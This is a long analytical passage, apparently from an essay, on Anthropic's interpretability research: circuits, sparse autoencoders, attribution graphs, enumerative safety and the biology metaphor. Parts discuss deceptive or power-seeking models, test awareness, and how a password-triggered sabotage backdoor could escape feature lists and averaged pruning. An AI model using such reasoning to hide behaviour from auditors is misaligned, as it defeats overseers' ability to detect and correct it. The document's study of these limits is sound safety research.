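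A common way to check such a result is to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. That would not expose this mistake, because adding more snout, fur and eyes does make the network more likely to classify the image as a dog. Tracing the network's connections would expose it. When Olah and colleagues did this in InceptionV1, they found that the network handles heads facing left and heads facing right in separate pathways, which inhibit each other and then feed into neurons that respond to both. A probe could also score well on a much cruder network that detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

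Olah thought of circuits as an "epistemic foundation" for interpretability. Mathematicians rarely write proofs in terms of axioms, and programmers rarely write machine instructions, but both can work at that level when they need to settle whether something is true. Olah hoped that interpretability researchers would likewise work mostly with higher-level abstractions, and reduce a claim to features and circuits when they needed to check it.

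The dog example is convincing, but it is an illustration, and Olah did not measure how often probes mislead people. The probe does show that the layer contains enough information to recognise a dog's head, which is all anyone needs for some purposes. But it could give the wrong answer for a picture of fur and snouts with no head in it. A probe for lying that had learned to detect nervous phrasing could fail in a similar way.

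By 2025 the team defended bottom-up work on somewhat different grounds. Olah had argued earlier that people who search from the top down will believe false things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* instead emphasized the difficulty of thinking of the right hypothesis. The team expected this to be harder than testing one, especially as models become more capable, and allowed that simpler tools such as linear probes might be enough for the testing. This argument is easier to defend, but it does not require a full account of anything, because a tool that suggests good hypotheses can be very incomplete.

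Olah's argument also depends on close study of small parts being less prone to error, and the record on that is mixed. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, denied that the neuron that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars was responding to "some subtle shared feature". He now thinks it detects such a feature, a V shape. He may have been wrong then or may be wrong now, but both readings came from looking closely at a single neuron.

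*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such sums, so the researchers could see exactly when each feature was active, which gave them an unusually good check on their own interpretations. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from example texts. For instance, they had taken one feature to stand for sums ending in 5, when it actually stood for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They wondered how much worse their labels must be for dozens of slightly different features concerning refusal. People who work from the bottom up can evidently also see what they expect to see. But the researchers discovered these mistakes by using a more exact level of description, which is what Olah thought a foundation was for.

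The last assumption is that researchers can break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits. This is trivially true in one sense, because the weights determine the output, but the breakdown is useful only if it is manageable and reliable. Descriptions of features are approximate, so errors add up over a long chain of them, whereas a long mathematical proof can be as certain as a short one because every step is exact.

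The earlier hand-traced circuits were parts of the network itself, but the attribution graphs used since 2025 describe a replacement model built around a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT that reproduced every activation in its training data might do so by a different mechanism. Whether the replacement model works the way the original does therefore has to be checked. In their example, the prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia, and the model has to complete the matching pair for Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The CLT's graph had no such chain, because the CLT had compressed it into features in the first layer. If the original model does use such a chain, the CLT's graph is easier to read but wrong about how the model works.

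### What "full" could mean

A mechanistic account could be full in the sense that researchers have found every feature, like a complete parts list for a machine.

A mechanistic account could also be full in the sense that researchers have explained every step of the computation, or that they can check any particular claim when someone raises it. Coverage, explanation and checkability are easy to confuse, but a team could achieve one without the others.

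A list of a model's parts does not explain how they work together, and even a complete explanation might be useless for checking claims if it were too large for anyone to search. The foundation argument depends on being able to check claims, and checking a narrow claim may require neither full coverage nor a complete explanation. For example, to find out whether a model chose its rhyme in advance, researchers need to understand only the parts involved in that line of verse. But any part of a model could falsify a claim that the model will never do something. Enumerative safety is an attempt to deal with claims of that sort.

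### How many features the team has found

The best evidence on coverage comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, but 65% of these were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working features. Amodei later wrote that the team had found over 30 million features in this model, which is closer to the size of the dictionary than to the number of working features.

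Amodei also guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 12 million features, which came from a single layer in the middle of the model, are at most 1.2% of the total. At one minute per feature, a person working full-time would need about 100 years to read those 12 million and more than 8,000 years to read a billion.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude has. Claude could list every London borough, for example, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They also looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often its name occurred in text. In a dictionary with 12 million working features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its name made up roughly one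 token in 12 million, or slightly less. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features to have the same chance. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with their existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had, which they called untenable.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah described the missing features as a kind of dark matter. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and which streets intersect. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times the roughly 13 million features found so far, or about 1.3 billion, close to Amodei's later figure. Very rare features might be the vast majority,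 though individually less important, and some might be impossible to find without a breakthrough. Olah suggested studying them indirectly, as astronomers study matter they cannot see.

This reasoning assumes that everything a model knows about has its own feature, which may not be true. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a model with features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could represent New York City by combining them. The model might represent the coffee shops the same way, in which case a billion is too high.

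There may be no correct number of features. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku produce the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with that word, and no feature was active on all twelve. Features seemed to be more specialised in larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). If bigger dictionaries keep dividing concepts more finely, researchers can't tell from the count how close they are to finding every feature. Templeton and colleagues doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it.

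### How much of the computation the features explain

Researchers can also ask how much of a model's activity the known features account for, which does not require knowing how many are missing. The 2024 autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, so up to 35% was left over. The 2025 paper reports a similar measure for CLTs:

| Largest CLT for each model | Small 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
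|---|---|---|
| Features in the CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The cross-layer transcoder for Haiku was three times as large as the one for the less capable model but still had almost twice the error, which suggests that more capable models are harder to explain fully.

These errors compound as they pass through the layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by running the replacement model without correcting its errors and checking whether it chose the same next token as the original model. It did so 50% of the time. The test used the small research model, not Claude, and included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the score, while leaving out the original model's mistakes may have raised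 it.

An attribution graph avoids the problem by including error terms, which nobody can interpret. In one example, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% could be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter", a term Olah had used for features too rare to find. They use it for everything the replacement model fails to reproduce, whatever the reason.

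Sometimes the error terms hide everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, but the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error. Safety researchers would especially want explanations for unusual inputs like this, but a CLT trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

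The corrected replacement model can get the answer right without working in the same way as the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but seemed slightly worse in this respect, so adding features does not necessarily bring the team closer to a full account.

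### Checking a claim when someone raises it

The most relevant figure for checking progress toward a full mechanistic account is the team's estimate, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that attribution graphs gave it satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The team said this was hard to quantify, and the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying. Even in the successful cases, they believed they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

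When the method works, it can show how a model reaches an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have worked out Texas first or memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both a path through Texas features and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so it does use the intermediate step alongside the direct path. A trained researcher could often spot the key mechanisms in such a graph within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it took longer.

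Many of the failures involve attention. In one prompt, the narrator mentions visiting Aunt Sally, and the text later stops at a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this only to the earlier "Sally". The team's 2021 work on induction heads could explain why the model attended to that word, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might count as a regression here. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph did not show how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

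A graph also leaves out inactive features, which are sometimes the ones that matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher needs to know why these features were inactive, but they appear in the graph only if the researcher already suspects them and adds them.

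Size is also a problem, because even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections before the team trims it. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no error terms or removed parts fed into it. The default setting reduced it to 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58. Even for a single prompt, making an explanation small enough for people to take in makes it less complete. The team's most consistent finding in 2025 was how complex the mechanisms were, and it thought only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully.

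### The hope for larger structure

Activation space is too vast to understand point by point, so researchers divide it into features that they can consider separately. Olah had anticipated that there might be too many features as well, and he hoped to find some higher-level organisation among them, much as a database with millions of entries can still be understandable because it has a structure.

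The simplest structure he had in mind is a family of features that differ in one respect, such as curve detectors at different angles. The weights between families often follow the same pattern, so understanding one member largely explains the rest. He and his colleagues had also wondered whether networks have larger structures comparable to a heart or a respiratory system. In image models whose layers split into branches, related neurons tended to appear in the same branch, and a small experiment found a similar organisation in a model without branches.

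Olah also hoped that different networks would develop the same features and circuits, so that work on one would carry over to the next. This matters for a company that keeps replacing its models. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four image models, but they called their evidence for this hypothesis anecdotal. They wrote that if it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

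Research on language models has since provided some support for the idea of larger structure. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that features with related meanings point in similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. This makes a dictionary of features easier to navigate, but it does not reduce the number of things to understand the way a family of curve detectors does.

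Ameisen and colleagues got a more impressive result with arithmetic. When they considered only features involved in adding two numbers, they could interpret most of the connections between them, for all 10,000 sums at once. Features for particular pairs of final digits fed into features for the final digit of the answer, while parallel paths estimated the answer's size. This is close to the original goal of an account that does not depend on the prompt, but it covers only one very orderly task. Outside such areas, the team mostly found these general connections hard to understand. It also had to group similar features by hand to simplify its graphs. It concluded that its dictionaries were too "flat" and that it probably needed a method that could represent concepts at several levels of generality.

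Olah also discussed using AI systems to do the interpreting, as another way to cope with the scale. He thought this might prove necessary, but he compared it to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which establishes that the theorem is true without giving people a proof they can follow. He also worried about relying on one AI system to confirm that another is safe.

### The aim in 2026

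In 2026 the team made much more use of AI systems as interpreters. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, said that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs had taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented the new method as a convenient interface for interpretability. Such an interface can be very useful without bringing researchers closer to a full mechanistic account.

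The July paper on the Jacobian lens partly fits the older programme. In Anthropic's summary, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". This describes the sort of large-scale organisation Olah had hoped to find, but he expected such claims to rest on well-understood circuits, and this one rests on experiments with the lens. The automatic processing, which is most of what a full account would have to cover, remains largely unexplained.

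Turner and colleagues still stated the original aim as a hope in August 2026, but Lindsey's December update gave priority to work with nearer-term uses.

Some investigations still use circuits as a foundation. For example, researchers used an attribution graph to check a hypothesis about the rigged code tool drawn from a natural language autoencoder's output. Olah had imagined reducing convenient descriptions to the underlying circuits in this way, but he had hoped it would work for any claim about a model, not only for one answer at a time.

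## Enumerative safety: from a list of features to claims about all behaviour

Researchers can explain one of Claude's answers by studying only the parts of the model that produced it. Studying answers one at a time can't verify a claim that Claude will never lie, because there is always another prompt to try. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues suggested that listing every feature in a model might let researchers rule out whole kinds of behaviour. They called this the most promising path they could see towards such claims.

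The idea became known as enumerative safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of the idea, credits the phrase to Neel Nanda, a co-author of the team's 2021 framework. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on SAEs from outside Anthropic, traces enumerative safety to Elhage and colleagues and calls it an "ambitious dream". By that paper's definition, a complete list of a model's features would give people an understandable explanation of its computations, and therefore a guarantee against dangerous behaviour such as deception.

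### Why passing tests is not enough

As a formula, the claim that safety researchers want looks like this:

∀x ¬B(x)

Here x is an input, and B(x) means that the model, given x, deliberately does some bad thing B, such as lying. The symbols ∀ and ¬ mean "for every" and "not", so the line means that no input makes the model deliberately do B.

The word "deliberately" excludes honest mistakes, such as giving the wrong year for a treaty because the model learned the wrong year. The model is lying if it has the right year and gives another one to mislead the user. Olah thought that leaving out honest mistakes might make the problem slightly easier, though he found it very unclear how to define a deliberate failure. One reason it might help is that a lie depends on information the model has but doesn't share, such as the right year, and this information might show up among its features.

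Ordinary testing can't establish a claim of this form. Suppose a developer tries a million randomly chosen prompts and the model never lies. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the developer can be 95% confident that the model lies on fewer than three prompts in a million. If users send a billion prompts a day, it could still lie up to 3,000 times a day. This limit also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which they may not if someone is trying to make the model misbehave. The developer can't test every possible prompt either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens.

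*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the same point in terms of logic. It classes safety as Π₁, a type of statement about every case. One bad run refutes such a statement, but passing any number of tests does not prove it.

Using features does not automatically solve this. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to build a simplified stand-in for a language model, and from it derives a limit on the original model's population risk, which is its average error over some range of inputs. Such a limit is useful for many purposes, but a model can meet it and still fail disastrously on rare inputs.

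Elhage and colleagues also considered and rejected the shortcut of studying a network only on a narrow range of inputs. In their toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions, so a researcher could understand the network on such a range without fully resolving superposition. They thought safety claims needed an account that holds for all the inputs a model normally gets and for unusual ones.

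### How a list could cover every input

You can prove that a vending machine will never dispense beer by opening it and checking every slot. The number of slots is limited, and if none of them holds beer, no sequence of coins and buttons will dispense it. Pressing buttons can't prove this, because the possible sequences are endless and an untried one might work.

A language model processes every prompt with the same weights and, if the theory is right, the same features. A complete list of features would therefore let researchers make claims about all prompts, including those that no tester would think of. Elhage and colleagues wanted a "universal quantifier", the ∀ in the formula above, over the basic units of the network's computation. They also hoped to catch "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody had thought to look for.

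A useful language model needs some concept of deception, if only to follow a detective story. Elhage and colleagues recognised this in a footnote, writing that showing a model has no deception feature "isn't quite what we want". They suggested a subtler claim, that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. These might be, for example, the circuits that determine what the model tells the user.

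In its simplest form, the argument for enumerative safety needs four premises:

1. Everything relevant that the model does goes through its features.
2. Researchers can find all the features.
3. Researchers can judge whether each feature is safe.
4. Safe features can't combine to cause harm.

If all four premises are true and every feature is safe, the model is safe on every input. Elhage and colleagues never set out the argument this way, and their footnote suggests that they would have rejected the last two premises as they stand. But those two premises would make the list manageable by letting researchers go through it one feature at a time.

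### Behaviour without a feature

A network can show a consistent behaviour without having a feature for it. Suppose a network trained to rank job applicants learns to take off a fraction of a point for certain postcodes, schools and hobbies. Together these deductions might put one ethnic group at a serious disadvantage. Someone who read through the network's features would find postcodes, schools and hobbies, but nothing about ethnicity or discrimination.

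A defender of enumerative safety could fairly answer that the claim never covered this failure, because it is not deliberate. But that answer shows how much the word "deliberately" leaves out.

The defence works less well against an argument that Segerie quotes from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. A model that has never had a chance to seize power doesn't need a plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory doesn't need a plan for a jungle. The model could make a plan if the chance came. Until then, its features might include general abilities to reason about goals, other people and whether anyone is watching, all of which a good assistant needs. The failure would be deliberate even though researchers could not have found a plan for it beforehand.

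Segerie adds that some of a model's reasoning can take place outside the model. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, its behaviour depends on the recipe as much as on the network, and a list of the network's features doesn't include the recipe.

The best reply is that the model would still have to use its features to make the plan or follow the recipe, so researchers who knew all the features could watch for suspicious activity as it happened. A complete list would still be very valuable for monitoring the model in use, but it would no longer guarantee anything in advance.

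It is also unclear what belongs on the list. In the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah discussed evidence that some features may have more than one dimension. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a continuous curve, with midnight on Tuesday somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday. If every point on the curve counted as a feature, the list would be infinite.

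Olah thought most interpretability research could adapt to this quite easily. He considered it more important that representations add up and scale linearly, and wrote that if this assumption was wrong, it was "back to the drawing board". Curves themselves don't seem to be a serious problem for enumerative safety, because researchers could judge a whole curve at once, and "times of the week" is no harder to assess than "Tuesday".

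### Features nobody has found

By 2024 the team had probably found only a small fraction of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. This is worse for safety than if the missing features were a random sample, because SAEs tend to miss concepts that rarely come up in text. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a domain of such concepts, and also reports that explaining features in detail is prohibitively expensive.

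*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) shows how much an SAE's training text can matter. The researchers adapted an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, using a mixture in which half the text concerned safety. On a particular pool of training examples, the adapted SAE had 58,729 active safety features, 8% more than the original's 54,390. The original had probably missed some, although the count can also rise because an SAE divides the same concepts more finely.

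The worst case is a feature hidden on purpose. Suppose an attacker trains a model to sabotage code whenever a prompt contains a secret password. An SAE learns from activations, so if the password never appears in its training text, the feature that detects it may never be active, leaving the SAE with no examples of it to learn from. Training on more text doesn't help unless that text contains the password.

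Researchers may be able to cover rare features without listing them if features come in families that follow a rule, much as mathematicians prove things about all even numbers without checking each one. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah gave the example of neurons for a particular token in a particular language. A rule that described all such neurons would cover the rare ones too. However, a detector for a secret password is unlikely to belong to a family.

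One could also leave some features unidentified and show that they have too little influence to matter. This would require the unexplained part of the model to be small, and it was not small with the team's dictionaries.

### Judging features one at a time

Segerie thought the search for dangerous features was misguided because no feature is good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous object, which a content filter also needs to do.

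In the team's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one feature was active on text about secrecy and discretion, including a mention of covert operations and a remark about giving to a synagogue under a pseudonym. When the researchers set this feature to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user. So the feature can contribute to deception, but it also seems to represent something that a discreet assistant needs. The researchers warned that finding such features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

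*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* gives an example of judging a whole dictionary in practice. A language model classified each of the dictionary's 131,072 features as related to safety or not, based on short descriptions. It classified 11,470 as related to safety, or about 9%. Of these, 8,718 were ever active on the pool of examples mentioned above. The paper's main method selected 54,390 features from the same dictionary for the same pool, more than six times as many.

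This was not a problem for the researchers, who only wanted to choose good training data, but it would be a serious problem for a guarantee, because someone would have to decide which of the two lists was right. Even a perfect list of safety-related features would not be a list of unsafe ones, because it would also include features that help a model recognise and refuse harmful requests.

Segerie also pointed out that researchers had already tried labelling all the neurons in image models automatically, and that this had not changed how anyone makes such models more robust. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those neurons were polysemantic and so were poor units to label. Segerie wrote in August 2023, two months before Anthropic's first major paper on SAEs, which were supposed to provide better units. But better units don't solve the problem in the gun example, because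 researchers still have to find out what the model uses the feature for.

That is why Elhage and colleagues wanted to make claims about circuits. A deception feature is harmless when it helps a model understand novels, but may not be when it helps the model choose what to tell its user. Segerie dismissed Olah's later version of the idea as enumerative safety with circuits in place of features. This is a little unfair, because circuits do answer the objection about guns, though they also make the task much bigger.

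### A billion features and their combinations

Many dangerous abilities consist of harmless parts. Segerie compares features to atoms, because we can learn little about how dangerous a molecule is by looking at its atoms. His example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. This probably involves features for the date, the location and what the user needs. None of these is objectionable, and a model without them would be less useful. But a model that combined them might be able to detect whether it was being tested.

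So researchers would have to consider combinations, and there are a great many of them. With N features, the number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2. For a billion features, this comes to about 5 × 10^17. Suppose that an automated system could make a million reliable judgements per second, which is very generous:

| What the system has to judge | Number of judgements | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature by itself | 10^9 | 17 minutes |
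| Every pair of features | 5 × 10^17 | 16,000 years |
| Every group of three | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5 trillion years |
| 100 important connections per feature | 10^11 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 deception features, each paired with every other feature | 10^12 | 12 days |

The first three rows show why it is so tempting to judge each feature on its own. Hundreds of features can be active at once, so even groups of three are a small fraction of the combinations that can occur.

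The last two rows show possible ways to reduce the work. Most pairs of features are probably unrelated, and if each feature had only 100 connections that mattered, checking them all would be comparatively easy. Researchers could also stop trying to cover every danger and check only the connections of features they were already worried about. That would take 12 days, but it would miss dangers they hadn't thought of, and finding those was a large part of the reason for making the list.

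Checking direct connections is not quite enough, because features also influence each other through intermediate steps. With 100 connections each, a feature could in principle reach 10 billion others within five steps, which is more than the model contains. The deception features would then almost always have some influence on any given circuit. Researchers could at most say that the influence is small, and they would need to know that it stays small on inputs they haven't tried.

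Whether the 100 in this example is realistic depends on interference weights, the accidental connections that arise because features share a limited space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these weights may be the main obstacle to describing how a model works on all inputs. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, and the researchers worried that they would eventually need billions of features.

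Olah and colleagues thought that alignment research could probably ignore interference weights, though they were not fully convinced. These weights don't help the model and usually make its predictions slightly worse, so a deliberate plan seems unlikely to depend on them. But one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network go wrong, often designed to do so. Ignoring interference may therefore be reasonable if the worry is that a model will scheme, but not if it is that a user will trick the model.

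In 2026 Turner and colleagues tested how many connections they could remove from a real, though tiny, language model. Its 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights when written out as separate connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the least effective 70% of these increased the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, meaning the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% increased the loss by 0.1 nats, and the probability fell by about 10%.

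The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, or 17 for every parameter in the original model. Even the connections that clearly helped the model outnumbered its original parameters. The researchers suspected that a better set of features would give a sparser result, but as it stands, the experiment is evidence against the hope that removing the noise leaves a readable network.

Another problem with removing connections like this is that Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness of each connection as an average over roughly 537 million tokens of training text. A connection that matters only when a prompt contains a secret password would look useless by this measure, so researchers would remove it before they started looking for danger. Using an average to decide what goes on the list brings back the reliance on averages that the list was meant to avoid.

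### What became of the idea

Anthropic's researchers became less confident about enumerative safety quite early. In 2022 they considered it the most promising path, but by May 2023 it was a north star that Olah described as "a vague, highly speculative idea". He thought it might be reachable if researchers could solve both superposition and the problem of scale, and he referred readers to the 2022 paper without using the term "enumerative safety". His account seems to be the last time the team set out the whole argument, from a complete list of features to a claim about everything a model could do.

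The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet produced the team's longest list of features up to then, but it did not return to enumerative safety. The researchers wrote that the interesting question was when the safety-relevant features are active. They also hoped that interpretability could serve as a kind of test set for safety, showing whether a model that behaved well in training would continue to do so in use. A test set covers only a sample of behaviour, so this was a much more modest goal than a claim about all behaviour, although they still wanted their analysis to hold for unusual inputs.

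After that, the team mostly wrote about what enumerative safety would require. In July 2025 Olah and colleagues wrote that the "most ambitious vision" for the field needs a global analysis, one not limited to particular prompts. The team had set that requirement aside in its main method at the time, the attribution graph. Turner and colleagues were still working on global analysis in August 2026, but they did not introduce it as a route to guarantees about behaviour.

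The team made weaker claims for the idea over time and then mostly stopped mentioning it in its publications, though no one at Anthropic seems to have announced that it was wrong or that the team had abandoned it. This is only indirect evidence of what the researchers believed, since people don't repeat their long-term hopes in every technical paper. But a team that still expected to produce such a guarantee would probably have mentioned it when discussing safety.

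The hope of finding unknown unknowns has done better, because it does not need a complete list of features. One bad feature is enough to show that a model has a problem, even if researchers have missed many others. Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs on similar grounds in a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering new ones. They include auditing and safety among the possible uses.

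Google DeepMind's interpretability team was more open about changing its mind. In December 2025, Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team no longer aimed to understand models completely and would work on problems where it could measure progress on current models. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which simple changes to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

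## The microscope and the biology of a model

Anthropic's team compared its research to biology and its tools to a microscope. The comparison also gave the team a way to justify incomplete knowledge, because biologists can publish findings about an organism without understanding all of it.

### Two meanings of "microscope"

Olah and his colleagues first used the word "microscope" for a different idea, which Nick Cammarata had named microscope AI and Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah thought safety researchers had too readily accepted that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that take actions in the world. Developers could instead train a model only to predict data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Google Translate, for example, is useful for its translations, but a microscope would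 give people access to everything the system had learned about languages in training.

Olah had earlier compared visualising a network to looking through a telescope. People learn something about the telescope, he wrote, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". In this version of the metaphor, the model is the instrument people use to study the world.

Hubinger, giving his own interpretation of Olah's views, said Olah saw four ways for interpretability to make AI safer: auditing models before release, designing them more deliberately, giving them feedback on how they reach their answers, and microscope AI. He wrote that Olah mostly agreed that agents would be more competitive than microscopes, but thought microscopes might still work if the whole field changed its priorities, or if the leading developers were far enough ahead to do without agents for a while.

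By 2025 the metaphor had reversed, with the interpretability tools as the microscope and the model as the specimen. Anthropic wrote that it was trying to build "a kind of AI microscope" to identify patterns of activity inside Claude, and this is the microscope the team pursued. The team may have come closest to microscope AI in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where it applied the Jacobian lens to a raw protein sequence and got words for the protein's function. But this was a fluorescent protein, and the researchers were testing the lens, not trying to learn about proteins.

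The difference affects how useful partial knowledge of a model is. Someone who uses a model to learn about proteins can check each finding in a laboratory, even if a thousand more remain undiscovered, and loses little by missing them. Missing a single one could have serious consequences for someone who wants to know whether the model is safe.

### From cells to the mind

The comparison with biology is older than Anthropic. In 2019 Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and what counts as good evidence about them. In 2020 he and his colleagues talked about a "cellular biology of deep learning". *Zoom In* modelled its three claims about neural networks on the three claims of Theodor Schwann's cell theory, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. By 2021 they were comparing their work to anatomy and wondering about larger structures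 like organs. In a podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these models do, everybody would be desperate to find out how.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compared training to evolution, since both follow simple rules but produce intricate results. The team also compared features to cells and attribution graphs to a wiring diagram of the brain. They warned against taking the cell comparison too literally, because biologists know what a cell is, while the notion of a feature was still fuzzy. This is a serious weakness in the analogy, because two biologists counting the cells in a worm should get the same answer, but the number of features in a model depends on the size of the dictionary.

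In 2026 the team turned to the neuroscience of consciousness. Its comparisons had moved from cells and organs to whole organisms and then to the mind, and its work had moved further from the single weights Olah started with.

### What the biological framing permits

In 2025 the team thought interpretability was still looking for the right concepts, and that description would have to come before theory, as it often has in biology. A biologist can describe one organ in one species without a theory of life, and the team likewise presented its case studies without a general theory of models. It called them "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts, and admitted that they were a biased sample. A March 2024 note on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* had already suggested that qualitative work might be more central to interpretability than researchers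 are used to in other fields.

The study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why this can be worthwhile. The researchers searched ordinary text for places where the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active, and found it in a table of astronomical measurements. Each measurement had taken 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45.

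The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a context that few people designing a test of arithmetic would have thought to include. The volume was published in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

Asking Haiku would not have revealed the parallel paths that the graph had shown. When the researchers asked it how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.

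Case studies can also lead to more general measurements. The team gave Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small", and found that it used many of the same features in each language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. They then compared which features were active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. This loosely fits Olah's expectation, as Hubinger reported it, that concepts become clearer as models improve, until somewhere around human level they start to become alien.

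The trouble is that existence proofs can't do the work that enumerative safety was supposed to do. An existence proof has the form

∃x M(x)

meaning that there is at least one prompt x on which the model uses mechanism M. One good example is enough to establish this, but a safety guarantee has to cover every prompt.

The team recognised this and wrote that if its methods found no problem in a model, this should only slightly reduce suspicion that the model was dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that a method would find such a flaw a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 7.7%. If the method would find such a flaw 99% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

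The biological framing lowered the standard for a publishable result without officially changing the goal. The team still called the gaps in its understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful models are safe. But it also thought case studies were ultimately the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on what scientists discover with it. By that standard, a tool that produces a few striking discoveries could look better than one that works on more prompts but finds less striking things. The companion paper's systematic measurements helped correct for this.

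The comparison with biology also makes partial knowledge seem more natural than it is in interpretability. Biologists often know little about living tissue because it is hard to observe. Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a model, change any of them and run the same prompt again. They lack a way to make sense of what they record, and it isn't obvious that more case studies will provide one.

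### One rhyme, three methods

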